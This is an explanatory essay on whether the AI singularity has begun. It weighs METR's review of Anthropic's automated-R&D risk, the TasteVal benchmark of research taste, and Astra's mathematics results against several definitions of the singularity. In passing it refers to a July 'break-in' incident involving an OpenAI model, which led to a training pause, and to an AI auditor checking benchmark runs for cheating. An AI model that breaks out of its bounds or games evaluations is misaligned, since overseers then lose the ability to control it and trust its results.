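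Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that could automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models as of 15 July, ten days before the podcast came out, posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have crossed that threshold already. Altman could have made a better case for the singularity from this finding than from the OpenAI incident.

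### TasteVal

Good researchers also need to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from programming skill. The tested model designs an experiment and describes it to a second AI, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. There are eight open-ended AI research tasks, and each attempt can use a single advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

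Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding assistant, and compared each model with the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Doubling every three months would increase it sixteenfold in a year, but within the estimate's margin of error, the yearly increase could be anywhere from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

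The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up, even though models now reach the experts' level much sooner. Which of these matters more depends on what limits research. If laboratories are short of computing power, a model that wastes less of it is very valuable, but if they are short of ideas that no person would have had, the final score is probably the better guide.

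TasteVal also doesn't test the ability to choose a research problem, which is part of a researcher's job. Its tasks have quick, clear feedback, which many real research questions lack.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model of AI progress. The chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement is enough by itself to drive runaway progress, rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, within the window that Vinge set in 1993. They call the exercise naive. Even taken at face value, it puts superintelligence in the future, so it hardly supports the July 2026 claim that we were already there.

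An AI auditor looked for cheating in the TasteVal runs and found none in the final submissions of the newest models, including OpenAI's Astra. This is encouraging after the July incident.

### Mathematics

By August, according to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

These results are better evidence than the break-in that machines are surpassing people and that progress is unpredictable. Altman says almost no experts expected such progress at the start of the year. But proving a theorem is not self-improvement unless somebody uses the theorem to build a better model.

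### What the sceptics would have to change

Later events have weakened Marcus's count the most. In July he thought AI could do at most two of the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. One of those tasks is to make Nobel-quality discoveries with little human help. Astra's ten problems deserve some credit here, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

Judging other tasks on his list, such as writing a prize-worthy novel or screenplay, is a matter of taste, and there is no running score. A score of two out of ten is probably too low for December, but ten would be hard to defend.

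Marcus also denied that we had reached a point where nobody can see into the future. Altman would disagree, since by December he could not confidently predict 2029. But one executive's uncertainty about what will happen three years ahead does not show that nobody can predict it.

His main claim, that no machine is yet as good as the best people at everything, still holds. Yang's view that self-improvement depends on people also holds, though people do less of the work than they did in June. Bostrom's "first stirrings" was a fair description in the summer but is starting to sound a little cautious. None of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI show that models can now learn on the job.

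### Has it begun?

The singularity has not begun by Good's definition, because AI does not beat people at every intellectual activity and people still choose what its successors should be like. It has not begun by Vinge's either, because he expected a runaway that people could neither follow nor stop. After the break-in, people did both, though rather late.

Kurzweil would agree that the transition has started, but he already thought so in 2005, long before the incident, and he still dates the singularity itself to 2045. Von Neumann had a looser idea, that progress is speeding up towards a point where human affairs can't continue as before. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled gives this idea some support, but nobody can yet tell how close that point is.

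The answer depends on which news outlet's definition is used. Fortune described the singularity as AI surpassing people, which has happened in parts of mathematics but not in general. ABC's definition, in which technology can improve itself and people may struggle to control its progress, comes closest to being met. AI does help to improve AI, and the pause over Astra showed how easily researchers move their computing power elsewhere. But it is still an exaggeration to say that the technology improves "itself", because people set the goals and keep stepping in to help.

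By Altman's gradual definition, the singularity has begun. Researchers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them more, and METR has roughly estimated the effect. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, also thinks a "gentler singularity" may be under way, though he sees no evidence of a runaway beyond human control.

The break-in does not strengthen that case. If anything, it slowed the process Altman calls the singularity, because OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.
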